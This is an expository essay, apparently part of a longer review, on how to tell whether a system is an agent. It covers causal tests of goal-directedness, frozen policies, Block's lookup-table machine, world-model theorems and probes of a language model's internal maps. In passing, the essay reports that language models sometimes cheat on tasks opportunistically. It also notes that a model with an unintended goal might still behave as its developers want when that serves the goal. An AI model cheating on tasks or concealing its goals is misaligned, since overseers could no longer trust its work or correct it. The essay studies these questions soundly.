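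None of these results is unreasonable, because someone did design the thermometer to be accurate. But a reader who took the second result literally would conclude that thermometers make decisions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the frame, as Abel and colleagues later argued for agency in general. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters the lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden.

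### One agent or two?

The level of detail can also change how many agents there are. In actor-critic learning, a common method of training AI systems by reward, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one action brings a reward of 0.2 and another 0.6, and the experimenter swaps the rewards. The critic learns the new values, and the actor switches actions. But if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor keeps choosing the action that now brings only 0.2. The procedure therefore finds two agents, a critic whose goal is to predict accurately and an actor whose goal is to get a high prediction.

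Neither the actor nor the critic has the goal of getting reward, although the system as a whole seems to. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this is because a coarser model, containing only the action, the state of the world, and the reward, also describes the system accurately. In that model, nothing holds the critic's predictions fixed, so swapping the rewards changes the action, and there is a single agent that pursues reward. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved, for a version with a single action, that any change to how actions affect the state, or how the state affects the reward, leads to the same behavior in both models. The two counts of agents are therefore compatible, but looking at the actor or critic alone gives a misleading answer about what the whole system is trying to influence.

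The procedure can also merge agents by mistake. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it can learn only by watching what the person does. Both have the same utility, which measures how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences. Sharing a utility violates the assumption that nothing links one agent's decisions and utilities to another's, so the procedure labels the person and the robot as one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this error by changing how the procedure groups decisions.

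Two agents with the same utility are not always equivalent to one agent, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, they share a payoff of 2; if both choose 0, they share a payoff of 1; otherwise they get nothing. When both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so treating the pair as one agent would sometimes give the wrong prediction. The prediction would be right if each agent expected the other to make the best reply to its choice.

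Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their error was 89% lower than if they had assumed nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, their error was 9% higher than under that assumption. Whether a group behaves like an agent depends on how it combines its members' choices.

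### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the larger system of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, and is an agent.

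They say the same about most policies that AI systems learn from rewards. Once training ends, the policy is frozen, and it will generally carry on as before if its actions start to have different effects, so it fails the test on its own. The training process passes because training again in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

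Under this test, an object can easily count as part of an agent. If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, but it would be odd to credit the rock for this. The result is more informative for a trained policy, because it gives a reason to expect behavior that serves the training goal as long as actions have the same effects as in training.

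This causal criterion and the Bayesian one can disagree. Orseau and colleagues saw reason to treat AlphaGo's policy network as an agent. But if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the network alone would presumably keep playing for territory. Assuming that the network aims to win therefore predicts its moves well only under the usual rules. A system can fail the causal test and still be very competent, or dangerous, in the conditions it was trained for.

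MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of speed and degree, which makes the distinction between a system and the process that created it less sharp. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change, and how many kinds of change it can handle.

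### Can a language model pass with its weights fixed?

A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, usually stay fixed while people use it. The model can still respond to new information about what its actions do. Suppose a model is steering a robot to a charger, and someone tells it that the commands for left and right have been swapped. A capable model will swap the commands it sends, without any change to its weights.

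Whether this counts as adapting its policy depends on what "policy" means. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes a model's behavior as a policy that depends on both its weights and its context, the text it is given. If the policy is the complete rule that links every possible context to an output, the message doesn't change it, because the rule already covered contexts that include the message. If the policy is how the model steers the robot in this task, the message has changed it.

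Kenton and colleagues' treatment of people favors the second reading. They count people as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they mention that ordinary language makes it easy to tell people about such changes. One could also describe a person by a complete rule that links every possible life history to an action, and that rule would not change when the person heard the news. If telling a person about new consequences counts, telling a model about them should count too.

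The case is clearer for language-model agents with a memory. Some keep their weights frozen but save lessons from past attempts and load them into the context later, much like the mouse that learns from earlier runs. If such an agent's commands started to have different effects, it could discover this by itself and act differently next time. The system that passes would then be the model together with its memory.

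Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. Their concept of "functional agency" builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues, but also requires that the system can represent how actions lead to outcomes and that adapting maintains or improves its performance. They classify systems without running an experiment, excluding thermostats and crediting language models with adapting through context while their internal parameters stay fixed.

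Some experiments come close to the causal test. Arghal and colleagues also tested their language model in grids where it needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. The model collected the key in every run, compared with 17% of runs when there was no door. Without the door, the key no longer helped the model reach the goal, so the drop suggests that the key was mainly a means to that goal. But when two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, so the key may not have been only a means.

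An earlier experiment in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows why such results are hard to interpret. A user having a heart attack asked OpenAI's GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to seek medical attention. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it suggested taking the aspirin. GPT-4 seems to have changed its advice once its apparent goal, getting the user medical help, was assured. But the researchers warn that the added information might instead have subtly changed the model's goals. An experimenter can move the cheese without giving the mouse instructions, but a language model gets both its facts and its instructions as text, so it is harder to change one without affecting the other.

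None of these studies carries out the full procedure on a language model. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which shares an author with "Discovering Agents", instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a given task. The claim that a current model can pass with its weights fixed is therefore an inference from the definition and from how such models behave.

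Passing once would also be a weak result. Many thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling, and flipping it signals that the thermostat's actions now have the opposite effect. The thermostat adapts only to this one change, which its designers anticipated, and only when someone flips the switch. A language model can respond to a far wider range of changes, described in almost any words. To find out how wide, an experimenter could invent effects unlikely to appear in its training data, let the model discover some of them on its own, and check that it stops adapting when its actions no longer make any difference.

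## What does agent-like behavior reveal about what is inside?

Orseau and colleagues consider "it wants to win" a good short description of how AlphaGo's policy network plays, even though the network never looks ahead. But we can't tell from this description what goes on inside the network, or whether anything there corresponds to wanting to win.

### Dennett's two patterns

Dennett distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires describes a real pattern in what people do, which he considered "confirmed beyond skepticism." The second is that another pattern, with roughly the same structure, in the brain produces the first. The boldest version of this second claim is that every belief is a separate brain state, that these states have parts that combine like the words of a sentence, and that one state causes another when a person draws a conclusion.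 Dennett expected some loose version of this "language of thought" to prove correct, but he considered it an open scientific question. Someone could reject it and still predict people's behavior from their beliefs and desires as well as anyone else.

Dennett's main reason for expecting a second pattern was combinatorial explosion. When engineers give a system ten percent more inputs or words to recognize, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite, compact and fast, yet it keeps learning new behaviors and vocabulary almost without limit. It can't have a separate mechanism for every situation, so it must have some economical way of representing them. The only system like that he knew of was human language, so he summed up the argument as "what else could it be?" He thought this was a good reason to pursue the hypothesis of a language of thought, but no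 guarantee that it was true. He also admitted that every model of one so far had suffered from combinatorial explosion too.

The argument more strongly supports the claim that the brain uses some economical scheme than the claim that this scheme resembles a language. Neural networks have since suggested that a scheme can be economical without resembling a language. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, handles far more positions than anyone could list, but its weights don't resemble sentences.

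Dennett thought that rich enough behavior tightly limits what could be inside a system. Suppose a thermostat could see people shivering, use geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and buy its own fuel. It would need a far more complicated interior, which, unlike the original mechanism, would be useless for almost anything except heating rooms. Dennett would then say that the thermostat represents its surroundings, though he saw no "magic moment" at which representation begins.

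### A machine that looks up its replies

A lookup table is the hardest case for inferring architecture from behavior. It stores an output for every possible input history and does no further computation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine that could hold a conversation.

The programmers of Block's machine list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and keep those in which at least one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence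 of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the list.

Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He allows that Martians who think very differently from us could be intelligent. He also doesn't think he is changing the meaning of the word. If Jones played brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, we would stop thinking of him as a genius once we learned that he was copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioral test could detect this without examining how the machine works inside.

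The triangle in the balloon experiment shows how fast such a table grows. At each step, it faces one of six kinds of cell. If any kind could follow any other, there would be 6^T possible input histories after T steps.

| Steps | Possible input histories |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 10 | about 60 million |
| 100 | about 6.5 × 10^77 |
| 110 | about 4 × 10^85 |

Making a 100-step history ten percent longer multiplies the number of rows by about 60 million. But a table stays small if the behavior depends on very little. The triangle that followed walls needs only 24 rows, one for each context. AlphaGo's policy network also just reacts, but to far more possibilities. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are about 10^172 arrangements, though not all are legal. No network could store a separate move for each, so the policy network must compute something that carries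 over from one position to another.

Block considers an estimate that his own machine would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the size doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. He also considers a revised definition that counts a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition has already agreed that the internal process matters.

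This argument works against a behavioral definition, but it matters less to someone who treats behavior as evidence. If a machine the size of a laptop talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we like, we can be confident, without understanding how it works, that it isn't using Block's table, because the table wouldn't fit. But ruling out a table doesn't tell us which of the many other possible designs the machine has.

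### Could the agent be in the table's history?

Block's table would also need intelligent programmers. The researcher Scott Garrabrant made a related point in 2019, when he asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Producing a lookup table that behaves like an agent may require an agent-like process to find the right entries. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to pick out the right one. Garrabrant therefore suggested that the agent-like architecture must be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly when they count a frozen policy and its training together as an agent.

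Garrabrant wanted to define agent-like architecture broadly enough to include evolution. Natural selection could then count as the architecture behind the apparent purposefulness of a wasp that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The claim that agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture would also have to be about probabilities, because, as Block points out, a lookup table could in principle arise by accident. Even if the claim is true, we may learn only that an agent was involved at some stage, and not whether the system itself can plan for a situation that its makers didn't foresee.

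Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture." In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair tries to make it precise. Altair's working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

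Altair proposes running every policy in each of a large class of environments and discarding the policies that perform badly. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy could always get out by keeping to the left wall, which takes no planning. Some of the remaining policies would be lookup tables, so Altair also sets a maximum length for a policy's description. He hopes that the surviving policies must have more and more agent structure as they run for longer, the required performance rises and the maximum length falls. The maximum can't fall below the length of an ideal agent, or no good policy would survive.

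Nobody has proved this. Altair says it isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its terms, including the degree of agent structure, are still undefined. There may be a class of policies that perform perfectly with no such structure, and Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

Two papers have made progress on smaller questions. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that a lookup table with enough entries takes a longer program than computing the same function directly, even when the table is encoded as efficiently as possible. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* models policies as finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states, and infers something about their structure from robust behavior alone. Neither result shows that a good policy must plan. AlphaGo's policy network is much shorter than a table of positions, but it is still unclear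 how much agent structure it has.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one part of the architecture, a learned model of the environment, is necessary for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The model is a good estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

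The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent's policy depends on the goal and the history so far. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ limits how far it can fall short. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

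The proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how slippery the ice is in Kenton and colleagues' example, and has a mouse that skillfully pursues any goal the experimenter sets. The mouse must set off right from the middle square 100 times, returning there after each attempt. It can choose either the goal of ending up on the right at most r times or the goal of ending up there more than r times. The experimenter can require a different first move for each goal, so the mouse's first move reveals its choice.

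If r is 50, the mouse should bet on more than 50, because it usually ends up where it means to go. If r is 90, it should bet on at most 90. The experimenter raises r one step at a time and notes the value at which the mouse changes its bet. A perfect mouse changes its bet at 75, so the probability that it ends up on the right is about 75/100.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is at most

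√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.75, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065. The error shrinks as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the requirement for long enough goals. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error.

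By contrast, agents that care only about the next state need to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about those probabilities.

Their theorem doesn't cover agents that can't see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that to perform well on average, such an agent needs memory that works like a set of beliefs about what is hidden. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies the memory an agent needs when it has to infer its situation from its own experience.

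A world model is much less than the architecture that Altair describes. The experimenter supplies the goals in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a stored goal of its own. Richens and colleagues also stress that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A policy encodes a model in this sense if someone who knows the whole policy could work out the model from it. That would be true even of a giant table with a row for every combination of history and goal. An agent that followed the table would make the same bets as a planner, so the experimenter would recover the same model from both.

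Ruling out the table again requires an argument about resources. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that tables are practical only in fairly simple environments. If a table had no row for a kind of goal, it could at best interpolate crudely between the rows it had.

The theorem concerns new goals in an unchanging environment, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test changes the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent that does well across a large enough set of environmental changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Passing Kenton and colleagues' test requires much less than this, as the thermostat with a switch for heating and cooling shows.

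### Looking inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues, who tested how GPT-OSS-20B responds to useless keys, also examined its internal representations. They argue that behavior alone isn't enough to identify a model's goals. A model that doesn't reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, and a model with a goal its developers didn't intend might still do exactly what they want if that served its own goal. The same outputs can therefore fit several accounts of a model's beliefs and goals.

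The model received each grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. In the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

They then trained probes, which are small networks that read information from another network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One probe used the activations from just before the model started reasoning to identify what was in each square. It was about 70% accurate, and the positions it predicted for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe was only 39% accurate on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 76% for the first probe, so the activations seem to contain the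 information in a form that is hard for a linear probe to read.

The researchers used this decoded map to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some matches will be coincidences, because there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the map (87% compared with 83%). The researchers suspect that they lost information by reducing a blurry map to one position for the model and one for the goal. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but more candidates also make a match easier to find.

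Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, so the activations contain at least a rough plan. Reasoning raised the probe's accuracy on the next move from 42% to 66%, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The activations seem to shift from representing the grid's layout toward representing the choice of the next move.

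A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the change is little evidence that the decoded map guides its moves. Richens and colleagues also note that, because researchers train probes on the right answers, part of the world model may be in the probe.

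### Are language models made of shallow circuits?

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, argues that language models have become very capable "without apparent agent structure." A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps of computation can follow one another for each token. The post proposes that training fills the network with an enormous number of shallow circuits, each suited to some kind of problem, and that the model selects among them using simple cues. It guesses, in what it admits is a very speculative estimate, that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

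The evidence for this is mostly how models behave. On hard problems, they often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to develop a better one. When they cheat on a task, they seem to do so opportunistically, without hiding it carefully or making it part of a larger plan.

Models can also write out their reasoning and read it back, which allows many more steps. The post's author concedes that this complicates the account, but thinks that squeezing each step into a single token is a serious bottleneck. Commenters replied that a model can also draw on its internal states from earlier in the text, which hold far more information than the tokens do. Others pointed out that people rely heavily on shallow heuristics too, and that crude mechanisms can produce impressive thinking when they work together. One added that shallow circuits can in principle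 be combined into any program.

These replies make the comparison with a lookup table look weak. A model with only 1,000 circuits could form 10^30 different sequences of ten without storing any of them in advance. Such a model could handle problems that nobody anticipated, whereas Block's machine can give only answers that someone has already written down. Combining circuits is closer to the economical scheme that Dennett thought the brain must have.

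The post may still be right that models select their circuits with little planning. But we would also expect a system that plans badly to try one strategy after another, so we can't tell from this behavior which kind of system a model is.
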